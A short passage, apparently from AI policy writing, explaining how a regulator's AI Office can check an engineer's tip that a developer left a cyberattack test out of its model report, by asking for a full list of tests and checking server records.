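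An employee's report can be mistaken or incomplete, and the employee may have a grievance against the company, so the regulator should ask questions before treating the report as proof. If an engineer tells the AI Office about a cyberattack test missing from the model report, the AI Office can ask the developer to list all such tests without revealing what it has been told. If the test is on the list, the developer can explain the omission. If it isn't, the AI Office has evidence that the answer was incomplete, and it can look for the run in the server records to confirm the engineer's account.
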